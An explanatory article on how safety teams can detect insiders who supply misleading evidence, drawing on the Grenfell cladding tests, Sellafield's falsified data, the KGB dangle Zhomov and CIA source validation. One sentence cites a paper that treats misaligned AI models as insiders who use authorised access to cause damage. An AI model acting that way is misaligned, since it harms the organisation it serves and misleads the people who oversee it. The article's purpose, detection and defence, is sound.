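# Detecting a compromised insider who supplies misleading evidence to a safety team

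## How an insider can mislead a safety team

A safety team is any group that decides, from evidence other people supply, whether a product or system is safe enough to use. Examples include the inspectors who approve cladding for tall buildings, the engineers who accept nuclear fuel, and the staff at an AI company who judge whether a new model is fit for release. Such teams rarely run every test themselves, so the people who produce, select and summarise the results have a good deal of power over the decision.

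Organisations that worry about insiders supplying misleading evidence borrow methods from counterintelligence, auditing, forensic laboratories and the policing of research fraud. All of these methods share a problem, which is that honest people also produce strange-looking evidence and far outnumber compromised insiders. When several odd reports lead back to one employee, a manager has to decide whether to scrutinise that employee more closely, and how.

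### Insiders, and what "compromised" adds

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. The guide defines insider threat as the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, whether maliciously, carelessly or accidentally.

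Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. NPSA now defines the term by access alone, reasoning that any organisation with people in it carries some risk from them. So in both countries "insider" now describes nearly everyone at work, whether or not they intend harm.

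A compromised insider knowingly serves an interest hostile to the organisation's purpose, whether through recruitment, coercion, money, grievance or conviction. In *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), CPNI, the predecessor of NPSA, warned employers about people who seek a job in order to do harm and about existing staff whom a third party coerces or recruits. Vetting new hires cannot catch staff who turn later, and NPSA's *Personnel Security* describes insider acts by employees who joined with no malicious intent but whose loyalties then changed.

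Security vendors often use "compromised" differently. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), one vendor's adviser sorts incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, with "compromised" meaning that an attacker is using stolen credentials. If a stranger uses an employee's stolen password to file false results, the employee is a victim and falls outside the definition above. The two situations can look identical in a log, which is one reason to establish who filed a report before asking why.

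Most official definitions also refer to "a person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that this wording leaves out AI models, which now have their own authorised access and can use it to cause damage.

### From the test to the decision

When insulation for tall buildings is tested for fire safety, a laboratory builds a section of wall and burns it while instruments record the temperatures. Someone writes up the readings in a report, a certifier reviews the report, and a building inspector who saw none of this approves the product. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, set up after a fire in a London tower block killed 72 people in 2017, examined a chain of this kind. The offenders were manufacturers seeking sales, and no hostile outsider was directing them, but a compromised insider would have had the same opportunities to mislead.

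An insider who controls the specimen can rig a test before it begins. Celotex's insulation failed a large-scale fire test in February 2014. Building reported that the same product passed in May under a new name, on a rig that also contained non-combustible magnesium oxide boards. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* reports that thinner cladding panels, 8mm instead of 12mm, hid the extra boards. A reviewer could have checked every temperature reading without finding the deception, because the deception was in how the rig was built.

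An easier method is to make up the numbers in the raw record. In 1999 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) reported that somebody had falsified checks on the diameter of fuel pellets at its Sellafield plant. Workers admitted that they had copied earlier data, according to the European Parliament (2000). Copied figures are hard to spot one at a time because each was a real measurement of another pellet. A more careful insider would alter only the readings that fail.

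Whoever writes a summary can mislead its readers without including a false number. The Grenfell inquiry found that Celotex obtained a test report that left out the magnesium oxide boards used in the test, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. Kingspan, a rival manufacturer, passed a test in 2005 on one complete wall system and knew that the pass covered only that system, yet it sold the insulation as suitable for high-rise buildings in general, according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell’s deadly cladding*. When a French laboratory gave Arconic's cladding panels poor fire classifications in December 2014, the company did not tell the British body that certified them, Housing Today reports.

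At the review stage, an insider can mislead a safety team without touching the evidence, by vouching for somebody else's false report. It is very hard to tell afterwards whether the person who signed knew the report was false. Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate saying product could be used* recounts how Celotex misled one building control body into issuing a certificate for its product, so that body endorsed a falsehood it had not invented. The case against the Building Research Establishment, which ran the fire test, is more serious. The NZ Herald quotes the inquiry's chairman as concluding that it "was complicit in that strategy", but that does not establish what any one person there knew. Inside Housing reported that two Celotex witnesses had "no doubt" that the employee who wrote the test report knew about the boards, and that he firmly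 denied it. A safety team should not expect a signature to give a clearer answer than a public inquiry got with powers of cross-examination.

An insider who works close to the decision may only need to leave out one sentence, much as CIA officers forwarded reports from suspected double agents without a warning. The decision-maker then sees no sign of a problem in the file and has no reason to check older ones.

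A product can be safe even when evidence for its safety is false. Celotex says that in April 2018 it commissioned a test of the wall its earlier report had described, without the undeclared differences, and that this wall met the criteria. At Sellafield, workers invented figures for a secondary manual check after an automated system had measured every pellet, and a minister told Parliament that the fuel would be safe in use (Hansard, 2000). However, *The Misuse of Spreadsheets in the Nuclear Fuel Industry* describes some of the pellets shipped to Japan as having unknown mass and quality. Either way, the people relying on the manual check no longer had reason to trust it, and the fuel's safety could be defended only because the automated measurements did not come from those workers.

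### Why controls against theft miss this

An insider who gives a safety team false evidence doesn't have to take anything out of the building, so security measures designed to catch theft can miss them. Security staff can look for theft by monitoring what leaves the building or network, and by checking for large downloads, unfamiliar devices and people opening files they have no business with. A technician who submits a false report can log in at the usual hour, use the usual spreadsheet and deliver the report when it is expected. *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a guide from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), points out that access controls will not stop people who already have access, and that insiders can do incremental damage over a long period.

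Victims also welcome a misleading good test result, unlike a missing file, because it lets a product ship and brings bonuses. A safety team is less inclined to check good news, and its managers are even less inclined. An insider who wanted to block a safe product would have a harder time, because the engineers who built it would go through the bad result line by line.

CISA lists violence, espionage, sabotage, theft and cyber acts as the forms insider threat can take. It mentions "changing data", but as a way to disrupt systems and networks. A false report that disrupts no systems doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so an organisation that bases its defences on the list could easily overlook it.

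### Innocent explanations

Honest employees also supply evidence that is wrong, incomplete or suspiciously close to what the safety team wants to hear. To distinguish them from a deceiver, the team needs to make a comparison, and which comparison is useful depends on the innocent explanation it is considering.

Errors that all lean one way can suggest deception, because a careless technician's errors should sometimes make a product look worse than it is. By the time a report goes out, though, even honest errors tend to lean towards good news, because people recheck results they dislike and accept results they like without checking. It is therefore fairer to look for a one-sided pattern in the first record, before anyone has corrected it.

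Faulty instruments are easier to deal with because a team can swap them. If a colleague also gets odd readings from the gauge, the gauge is suspect. If the technician still gets odd readings with a new gauge, the original gauge is no longer the explanation. Measuring an object of known size will often answer the question faster.

Pressure to please is a difficult case because it can lead to intentional dishonesty. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* notes that employees breach security out of ignorance of the rules, but also deliberately, because of pressure of work. At Sellafield, workers knowingly supplied false figures. The nuclear inspectorate could not establish a motive, but in findings printed by Nuclear Engineering International it pointed to tedious work, poor ergonomic design and a data-logging system that was easy to manipulate. Nothing in the findings suggests that the workers served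 a hostile interest, so they were not compromised.

If work pressure is causing someone to falsify evidence, colleagues with the same manager and deadlines should be taking the same shortcuts, and the falsehoods should match what the manager wants to hear. Pressure is a less likely explanation if the falsification continues after the deadline, or if it helps an outsider and harms the manager. Often the data won't be enough to tell pressure from compromise, and only evidence about the person (money, contacts, threats) can settle the question.

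When a safety team suspects wishful selection, it should ask for the runs the researcher left out. A researcher who sincerely discarded six runs out of ten because the equipment was cold will usually still have the records of those six, and a reason for discarding them that applies equally to runs that came out well. A deceiver has a motive to hide that the six runs took place. A booking sheet or machine log gives an independent count of the runs, which the researcher's list should match.

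The person who gets the most difficult cases will collect the most anomalies, and may well be the best person in the office. A manager therefore has to compare that person with colleagues on similar cases. Better still, the manager can reassign cases at random and see whether the anomalies move with the cases or stay with the person.

None of this is proof. A skilled insider can choose a measure that overstates results, or keep a set of discarded runs ready for inspection. Each observation makes deception somewhat more or less likely, by an amount that can be calculated.

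### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 is compromised. This proportion, before anyone has looked at any evidence, is the base rate. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of compromised employees and 5% of innocent ones. In a workforce of 10,000, it would flag nine of the ten compromised employees and about 500 of the 9,990 innocent ones (the false positives). Nine of the roughly 509 flags, or about 1 in 56, would be correct. This share is the test's precision.

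The manager wants to know the chance that a flagged person is compromised, which is easy to confuse with the 90% chance that a compromised person gets flagged.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to carry around:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the person is compromised than if they are not. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds before the test were 1 to 999. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 999, or 1 to 55.5, which is again about 1 chance in 56. If a faulty gauge would produce an anomaly as often as a deceiver would, the anomaly has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

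The share of flags that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for a particular office. Databases of insider incidents include only detected cases. With the same test, about 1 flag in 6 or 7 would be true at a base rate of 1 in 100, and about 1 in 556 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a similar case for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to screen laboratory staff for spies. Its example assumes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave any reason to expect. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most spies, or a high one, to avoid failing innocent employees. The counts in the two polygraph rows below are the Council's, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

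| Test | Compromised people flagged (of 10) | Innocent people flagged (of 9,990) | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 9 | about 500 | 1 in 56 | 18 |
| Polygraph, low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 | 5 |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 | 51 |

With the high threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. Failing is now much stronger evidence that an employee is a spy than it was with a lower threshold, but passing barely reduces the chance, from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 1,245.

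A second test helps if it is independent of the first. Another flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the odds in the worked example from 18:999 to 324:999, or about 1 chance in 4. But independence is hard to achieve. Anxiety about being tested can disturb a polygraph reading, and an employee who fails once from nerves may well fail again for the same reason, in which case the second result adds very little.

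The Council advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only to trigger a detailed investigation, and never as a basis for action against the employee. It noted that doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. A safety team is often better placed, because it can check the technician's evidence by rebuilding the wall and burning it, even though it may have no reliable way to test the technician's loyalty.

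## How intelligence services test whether a source is under hostile control

An intelligence service usually has fewer ways to check a report than a safety team does. The events its sources describe take place inside a hostile government, so it can't recreate them, and it puts much of its effort into testing the source instead. Officers use the terms asset validation and source validation for the continuing test of whether a source is genuine, has the access he claims and is free of hostile control. A controlled source is one whose reporting an adversary directs. A common type is the dangle, someone an adversary sends to volunteer as a spy in the hope that the other side will recruit him.

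In 1987 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had one of its officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, pose as a willing source for the CIA. In *Beautiful in Another Context*, Alexander Orleans (2025) reconstructs the case from memoirs, histories and a few interviews. The official files still appear to be classified, and he notes that the published accounts sometimes contradict each other.

### The offer on the night train

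In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA division that ran spies against the Soviet Union, sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen of the division's agents. The CIA learned of the losses in bursts over the next two years, but not their cause. To stop the CIA from looking for a traitor on its own staff, the KGB supplied it with other explanations. One was that the KGB had technical access to the CIA's Moscow station. Zhomov brought another, which was that the KGB's domestic counterintelligence arm, the Second Chief Directorate, had caught the agents through brilliant surveillance, helped by careless American work.

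Zhomov was 32, had ten years' service and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In May 1987, in the last carriage of the overnight train to Leningrad, he passed a packet to Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief. It contained recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. In the note, Zhomov described his job accurately but did not give his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to leave for America. He also specified exactly how any future contact would work. The CIA gave him the cryptonym GTPROLOGUE.

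### True reports around a false one

In his second delivery, in June, Zhomov warned that the KGB would soon send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station to keep it too busy to deal with real ones. The KGB did so for several months starting in July, and the volunteers matched his descriptions.

Zhomov also handed over a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources arrested in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each of them. Only the explanation for their arrests was false. In Orleans's account, Zhomov gained the CIA's trust first and lied afterwards, but Orleans dates the list to June as well, which would put it before the first of the promised volunteers appeared. If that is right, CIA officers already had the false explanation when they saw another of Zhomov's reports come true.

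The KGB gave up little by doing this. The CIA already knew, or was finding out, that it had lost the people on the list. Running the false volunteers took some effort, but it also benefited the KGB directly. The CIA's managers feared that turning the volunteers away would expose Zhomov, so they told the station to take them on, and these worthless cases soon occupied most of its officers and time.

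The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) advises analysts to judge a source and the quality of his information separately, and warns that rating all of one source's reports as excellent, or all as poor, can lead to an intelligence failure. With Zhomov's list, for example, the CIA could check the names against its own records, but it had no comparable way to check why the KGB had caught those people. A manufacturer could similarly mislead a safety team by sending accurate temperature readings with a false account of why an earlier test failed.

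Checkable details are weaker evidence of honesty when an organisation is helping the liar. CREST's *A short guide to aid in deception detection* recommends that interviewers draw out as many verifiable details as they can and use the number of them to help judge whether an account is true. That may work on someone lying alone, who has few true details to offer, but Zhomov could offer as many as the KGB was willing to release.

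### Terms that prevented questioning

Under Zhomov's plan, Downing would park outside one of several named restaurants or cinemas every Friday night, leave the car unlocked with his briefcase inside, and go in. Zhomov would then get into the car, pretending to search the briefcase on the KGB's behalf, and leave documents there. Downing would leave any message for him in a specially marked envelope. The CIA accepted the plan. Downing went out every Friday, and Zhomov made contact about once a month, on an unpredictable Friday.

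This meant no CIA officer could question him at length. Even an ordinary secret meeting in Moscow could last only about four to seven minutes. If Downing had asked for a longer one, Zhomov could have replied that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence. A meeting abroad was impossible too, because officers in his directorate had no work reason to travel. The CIA could only leave written questions, which gave Zhomov and his colleagues plenty of time to compose the answers.

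A genuine KGB source might well have asked for the same terms out of fear of being caught, so the terms were weak evidence against Zhomov. But they ruled out most ways of getting better evidence. A safety team doesn't operate in Moscow and doesn't have to accept such terms. If a laboratory will answer only written questions and insists on choosing the date of every visit, the team can refuse to rely on its results.

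The CIA also chose to limit its testing of Zhomov. When counterintelligence officers wanted to send him test questions, some managers objected that this would "make him mad". He eventually got some of these questions, and the officers found his answers "vague or improbable". At other times he replied that he was saving his most sensitive information until the CIA had got him safely out of the country.

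### Redmond's four methods

Paul Redmond, at one time the CIA's chief of counterintelligence, was deputy head of its Soviet division when Zhomov appeared. He later described what a service can rely on when its source lives in territory that hostile security forces control. Orleans draws four methods from his account, all of which failed the CIA: having a spy inside the opposing service, weighing the value of the source's reports, corroborating them from elsewhere, and examining how the case began.

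A spy inside the KGB might have told the CIA that Zhomov was a dangle, but Ames, the KGB's source inside the CIA, had betrayed the agents best placed to do that. During 1990 Ames told the KGB that the CIA was running GTPROLOGUE, not realising that it already knew. Orleans suggests that Ames's handlers may have used the report to test him, since they could compare it with their own records. The CIA got no inside help until November 1989, when Sergey Papushin, a former officer of Zhomov's directorate, defected in New Jersey. Papushin recognised Zhomov from a photograph and gave no sign of knowing about the operation, but he said that Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter.

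The CIA was so eager for anything about its losses that Zhomov's reports seemed more valuable than they were. It would have done better to ask how much they harmed the KGB, which was very little. After the early deliveries, Zhomov never again produced anything "certain to hurt" his own service, in a phrase Orleans quotes.

Corroboration failed because the KGB was behind both the prediction and the event that confirmed it. The false volunteers' arrival on schedule showed that Zhomov knew the KGB's plans, but not whose side he was on, since an officer loyal to the KGB would have known them too. His explanation for the losses also seemed to fit a growing fear at the Moscow station that the KGB had developed undetectable surveillance, but that fear came partly from the losses themselves, so it was poor evidence of their cause.

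The way the case began gave reasons both to suspect the source and to trust him. Some officers were unsettled that a man who could explain the CIA's losses had turned up just when it most wanted an explanation. He had also immediately offered to spy and brought a finished communications plan, which the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have taken as signs of a dangle. But many in the CIA regarded his rank as close to proof that he was genuine.

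In a place where it was easier to operate, the CIA could have tried other methods, such as giving Zhomov a polygraph or having him followed. But Zhomov ran the KGB's surveillance teams around Moscow, so having him followed there wasn't realistic.

### The rule about staff officers

The CIA's faith in Zhomov's rank originated in a study that case officer Burton Gerber completed in July 1971. Gerber reviewed sources and volunteers whom James Angleton, then chief of counterintelligence, had condemned as false, and concluded that most had probably been genuine. He also noticed that the KGB had not dangled one of its own staff officers in any of the cases, which he attributed to fear that the officer might really defect. Over the years, his colleagues turned this observation into a rule of thumb that the KGB did not dangle staff officers. Some FBI agents reached the same view independently.

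Orleans found nothing to suggest that Gerber had ever offered the pattern as a guarantee, and it would be weak evidence for one. Suppose a reviewer finds no staff officers among 20 known dangles. Even if one in seven dangles were staff officers, a sample of 20 would include none about one time in 20. A staff officer who had fooled the reviewer would also be classed as genuine, so he wouldn't count against the rule.

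The rule became much more dangerous once the KGB knew about it. Ames had held several posts in the Soviet division and at some point coached his handlers on how to improve their dangles, so Orleans thinks he probably told them about the rule. Suppose that 20% of genuine KGB volunteers are staff officers, against 1% of dangles. Learning that a volunteer is a staff officer then multiplies the odds that he is genuine by 20. If the KGB hears about the rule and starts using staff officers for 20% of its dangles, the same fact leaves the odds unchanged. A CIA officer who doesn't know about the change will still multiply them by 20.

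Richards Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to argue that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. People tend to interpret conflicting information to fit their existing beliefs, so the deception can survive leaks and mistakes. That is a fair description of what happened at the Moscow station, although Gerber was not deceived. He was head of the division by 1987 and was still sceptical of Zhomov when he left the post in 1989.

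Any safety team that exempts a category of people from checking has a rule of this kind. If the team never repeats tests from an accredited laboratory, or never questions staff with 20 years' service, an adversary who learns this knows to recruit someone the team won't check.

### The warning signs

Orleans lists six warning signs that the CIA could have seen before the end. He adds that a sign that rightly raises concern in one case may also appear with a genuine source. The six signs differed greatly in strength as evidence.

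One sign was that Zhomov supplied little intelligence. He said that he had only peripheral or infrequent access to information that an officer in his position should have been able to get easily, and earlier dangles had made the same excuse. A second sign was that every attempt to validate him ran into obstacles or produced a poor answer. A third was that he controlled the case, because he decided when contact happened and his handlers had no hold over him except to threaten to expose him or to stop cooperating. But a genuine spy in Moscow might have been just as cautious about what he copied and whom he met. The letter drops also contributed to all three signs, so the signs were not independent.

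Zhomov's motives were a better clue. Papushin said Zhomov had a happy home, which contradicted Zhomov's story of a failed marriage, though colleagues can be wrong about each other's marriages. It is harder to explain why Zhomov never asked when he would leave the Soviet Union. He said he wanted to leave and was keeping his best information until he had left, so a frightened but genuine volunteer in his position would have had every reason to ask.

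Zhomov also suited the CIA's needs very well. He was not too senior, he had plausible access to the information it most wanted, and he could approach its officers without arousing suspicion. Some people thought he was too good to be true. Orleans replies that a genuine source can also fit this well, so the fit justified only closer scrutiny.

The remaining sign was the KGB's sloppy handling of the false volunteers, which exposed two of them. The Moscow station seems to have attributed this to the Second Chief Directorate's usual poor standards. Yet Zhomov explained the CIA's losses by saying that the same directorate had become extraordinarily good. This sign was perhaps the most useful of the six, because the CIA could have noticed the contradiction without any access to Zhomov.

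The CIA suspected throughout that Zhomov might be under KGB control. Gerber and Redmond took the case on because a genuine Zhomov would be a valuable source, and a false one would reveal which subjects the KGB wanted to mislead the CIA about. That reasoning is sensible, provided that somebody eventually finds out which he is. Orleans thinks that "the hunger", a case officer's craving for a spectacular success, may have made the scrutiny less rigorous. By April 1990, after nearly three years of accumulating evidence, the five people at headquarters with access to the case were holding a straw poll after each exchange with Zhomov, and a majority judged him genuine only about half the time.

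### An escape offer as a test

The CIA then stopped debating and offered to get Zhomov out. He would travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki, using a US passport that CIA technicians had altered. Zhomov agreed and supplied photographs, and the CIA left the finished passport for him at a hiding place in Moscow.

If Zhomov was genuine, the test would give him what he had asked for in his first note. If the KGB had sent him, he could pass only if it let him leave its territory with everything he knew as a counterintelligence officer. The CIA could then question him for as long as it liked, and he might really defect.

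He was due to leave on 10 July 1990 but had not reached Helsinki by 14 July. That night, on the Leningrad train, a man who may have been Zhomov slipped a furious note to the wife of Mike Cline, the new station chief. The writer complained that the identity in the passport was too risky to use, and said he would lie low and make contact when he felt safe.

A genuine source could have written that note. Suppose that one genuine source in four would back out at the last moment, while a controlled source always would. His failure to turn up would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises even odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that he was controlled, and still leaves a 20% chance that he was genuine. The Clines' arrival in Leningrad settled the matter. They were under unusually heavy surveillance and saw Zhomov openly working with the surveillance team. The division's managers concluded that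 the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

Zhomov's arrival in Helsinki would have been far stronger evidence that he was genuine, though still not proof, because a service willing to risk losing an officer can send a false defector. Angleton believed that Moscow had done this with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected shortly after President Kennedy's assassination. According to The Washington Times (2023), Angleton suspected that Nosenko had come to mislead the Americans about the assassin. The escape test therefore assumed, like the staff-officer rule, that the KGB was afraid of losing its officers. But Zhomov could exploit the rule without leaving Moscow, whereas passing the test would have required the KGB to risk losing him.

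The test also had drawbacks for the CIA. It exposed an escape route, and if Zhomov had been genuine, a successful escape would have removed him from the place where he was most useful. These drawbacks may help explain why the CIA waited three years. Orleans finds no evidence that anyone in the division accepted Zhomov's explanation of the losses as fact, but he thinks the KGB may have wanted only to buy time. Ames stayed free until a joint CIA and FBI hunt led to his arrest in 1994.

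A safety team can often set a simpler test on the same principle, by asking for something that an honest supplier can easily give and a dishonest one cannot. In the Celotex fire test, an outsider who took the rig apart after the burn would have found the magnesium oxide boards, and the inspection would have delayed an honest manufacturer by perhaps an afternoon.

### A checklist for deception

Analysts who suspect deception can also use a checklist. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits the standard version to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, and gives its four headings:

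- Motive, opportunity and means: does the adversary have a reason to deceive, a route for doing so and the resources?
- Past opposition practices: has this adversary deceived in this way before?
- Manipulability of sources: could the adversary be controlling or feeding the source?
- Evaluation of evidence: does the information hold up against other evidence?

Zhomov looks suspect under the first heading. The KGB had an agent to protect, a man in direct contact with the station chief, and all of Moscow's surveillance apparatus to draw on. *Deception Detection*, an anonymous guide on IrregularChat Wiki, lists under opportunity whether the source controls the flow of information, which Zhomov plainly did. The KGB could also manipulate him easily, since he lived and worked among its people.

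Checks under the other two headings could have helped the KGB. An analyst who looked up past practice in 1987 would have found that the KGB did not use staff officers as dangles, and would have rated the case less suspicious. An analyst who checked the evidence would have found a correct list and a correct prediction. To get a better answer, the analyst would have had to ask whether the KGB knew what the CIA believed about its habits, and whether the KGB had produced the corroborating evidence itself.

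No published experiment seems to have tested whether this checklist helps people detect deception. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, observed that the wider family of structured techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Researchers have done more work on a related technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several rival explanations. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested it on 227 people, using evidence from sources of varying reliability. In the few experiments so far, the technique as a whole has improved judgement little or not at all. Those experiments didn't test Pherson's checklist, but they are a reason not to assume that a list of sensible questions improves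 judgement.

In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) came closer to the problem of judging a source. They told 180 members of the public about a suspect with a 10% chance of being a mob hitman. Two police inspectors would report on him. There was also a 10% chance that both inspectors worked for the mob, in which case they would know the truth and always lie. An honest inspector would be wrong 5% of the time.

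If both inspectors report that the suspect is not the hitman, they are saying what honest inspectors would most likely say, so by Bayes' rule the chance that they are corrupt falls from 10% to a little over 1%. Participants on average raised it instead. If both report that he is the hitman, which is a surprising claim, the chance should rise to about 52%, but participants did not raise it enough. If the inspectors contradict each other, they cannot both be liars who know the truth, so the chance should drop to zero, but participants' average answer was about 25%. Participants reasoned better after they received reports from independent witnesses.

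The experiment's deceivers always lied, which made them much easier to investigate than the KGB's. Zhomov told the truth whenever it suited the KGB, so the accuracy of his list was little reason to trust him.

### Angleton and the opposite error

One response to a source like Zhomov is to distrust every volunteer, and the CIA had already tried something close to that. Angleton ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, according to a CIA article on the period. From the early 1960s he acted on the belief that the KGB was nearly all-powerful, that Soviet volunteers and defectors were probably fake, and that a Soviet agent held a high position in the CIA.

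Angleton was right that true information can be bait, as the Zhomov case later showed. But someone who holds this view firmly enough can explain away any evidence. He takes a false report as confirmation of his suspicion, and a true one as a sign of how much effort the KGB is putting into the deception. Every observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no volunteer can show that he is genuine. The escape offer to Zhomov avoided this problem because the people who made it had decided in advance what would count in his favour.

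Angleton's suspicion of volunteers did considerable damage. In 1968 the CIA's Inspector General, quoted in a declassified CIA study, criticised the Soviet division for "excessive pessimism" and a one-sided approach, and blamed its preoccupation with the Nosenko case. Redmond wrote that Angleton's staff had paralysed operations by assuming that the KGB knew about and controlled them all. If Gerber's study was right, most of the people Angleton had condemned were genuine, so the CIA had rejected more genuine volunteers than false ones.

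Angleton also suspected the CIA's own employees. According to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, some 40 officers in the Soviet division came under suspicion, and 14 faced a serious investigation. Angleton had nothing more against them than Russian ancestry or a surname starting with K, a clue he took from another defector, Anatoli Golitsyn. A surname beginning with K has almost no value as evidence, since many innocent people have one. Three senior officials later won six-figure compensation for the harm to their careers. It is unclear why colleagues let this go on for so long, but it may be partly because they trusted Angleton without fully understanding him. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) quotes the CIA officer David Atlee Phillips, who recalled that people seldom claimed to understand Angleton's pronouncements fully and "accepted [them] on faith anyway".

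After Angleton's forced retirement, the CIA overcorrected and trusted its sources too much. In Redmond's account, which Orleans quotes, the reaction destroyed counterintelligence at the agency, and cases under enemy control flourished. Officers refused to believe that their own sources could be false, particularly when a promotion was involved. Redmond worked in counterintelligence and might be expected to take this view, but the damage that Soviet, East German and Cuban double agents all did to the CIA in the 1980s was severe and supports his account.

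Trusting one source too readily can also lead a service to suspect another unfairly. In 1989 the CIA discarded information from Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic who had offered to help, because it thought he might be under KGB control. It apparently did so because of Zhomov's reports about dangles. Fedorenko was genuine. Ames was one of the few people at the CIA who doubted that Zhomov's warnings applied to Fedorenko.

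By 1987, when Zhomov approached Downing on the train, the CIA had begun developing a formal procedure for testing its sources for hostile control, in response to earlier cases. It introduced this procedure, the Agent Validation System, to its operations directorate in 1991, the year after Zhomov failed to reach Helsinki. Orleans argues that such reviews should never stop, because a source who was genuine at the last review may have come under hostile control since.

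## Keeping doubts about a source attached to its reports

A CIA officer who decided that a source was under hostile control still had to warn the people reading that source's reports. Between 1986 and 1994, officers sent policymakers 95 reports from known or suspected double agents without a proper warning. The practice continued after the CIA introduced the Agent Validation System. At least one of these reports reached Bill Clinton more than a year later, just before he took office in January 1993.

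### The 95 reports

After Aldrich Ames betrayed the CIA's Soviet agents, the KGB arrested many of them, forced others to keep reporting and supplied some agents of its own. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, CIA director John Deutch (1995) wrote that Ames had put Moscow in a position to pass "carefully selected 'feed' material" to the United States. He was most troubled that CIA officers had not told the reports' readers about their doubts about the sources.

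Of the 95 reports, 35 came from agents the CIA believed to be double agents and 60 from agents it suspected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames*. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on information from either kind of agent if they clearly disclosed the problem in the report. This was sensible because a double agent's reports could still be useful to a reader who knew they came from one.

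The warning depended on reports officers, who worked between the case officers handling the agents and the analysts reading the results. A reports officer turned an agent's raw material into a report and wrote the description of the source that the analysts had to rely on.

The accounts of these officers' motives do not suggest that they were working for Moscow. Some thought that the material was genuine, or that they had already screened out the disinformation, and feared that a warning would distract readers from valuable intelligence. The Pentagon was pressing for raw Soviet military intelligence as fast as possible, and the Soviet division still had to produce reports after losing most of its agents. The officers may have been right about many of the facts they passed on, but without a warning their readers could not judge that for themselves.

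The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* said that the number of cases attributed to the division's retired chief reports officer had risen from 16 to 27, which was most of them. But handling these reports was his job, and his successors kept leaving out the warnings after he left, so scrutinising him alone would not have fixed the problem.

Leaving out a warning about a source can greatly change what a reader concludes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a new Soviet missile has a certain capability. An honest agent would report the capability 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't, so his report raises the probability to 90%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is controlled, and that a controlled agent would report the capability whether or not it existed. The same report should then raise the probability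 only to about 63%. If the reports officer leaves out the doubt about the agent, the analyst will put the probability at 90% instead.

### How much harm the reports did

Officials gave different figures for how many of the 95 reports reached presidents. In November 1995 Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that 11 had, most of them under Ronald Reagan and George Bush. In December Deutch said "at least three". Deutch gave a minimum, so both can be right, and "at least three" is the safer figure to quote. They may also have counted differently, since Deutch referred to reports that featured in papers for the president and Specter to reports sent to presidents.

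They also disagreed about the effect on military spending. Specter first claimed that Soviet disinformation had led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons, though he soon became more guarded. His counterpart in the House, Larry Combest, said there was no evidence that the agents had passed on any false information. He thought the KGB had used genuine material to establish the agents' credentials.

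Deutch said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from "negligible" to "measurable but only on the margin". But he also told Congress that the tainted reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate" (quoted in Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence*, 1996). Investigators found no weapons purchase that rested on these reports alone, so the claim about wasted billions looks exaggerated. The smaller estimates are uncertain too, because the CIA had not fully reviewed every report from the double agents and the State Department did not take part in its survey of readers.

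Besides reminding officers of the rule, Deutch announced an independent Customer Review Process for sensitive reports from human sources. He assigned it to the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the US intelligence agencies as a whole. Analysts and counterintelligence officers would help validate agents from the start of each case. Case officers would earn promotion for the quality of the agents they recruited rather than the number.

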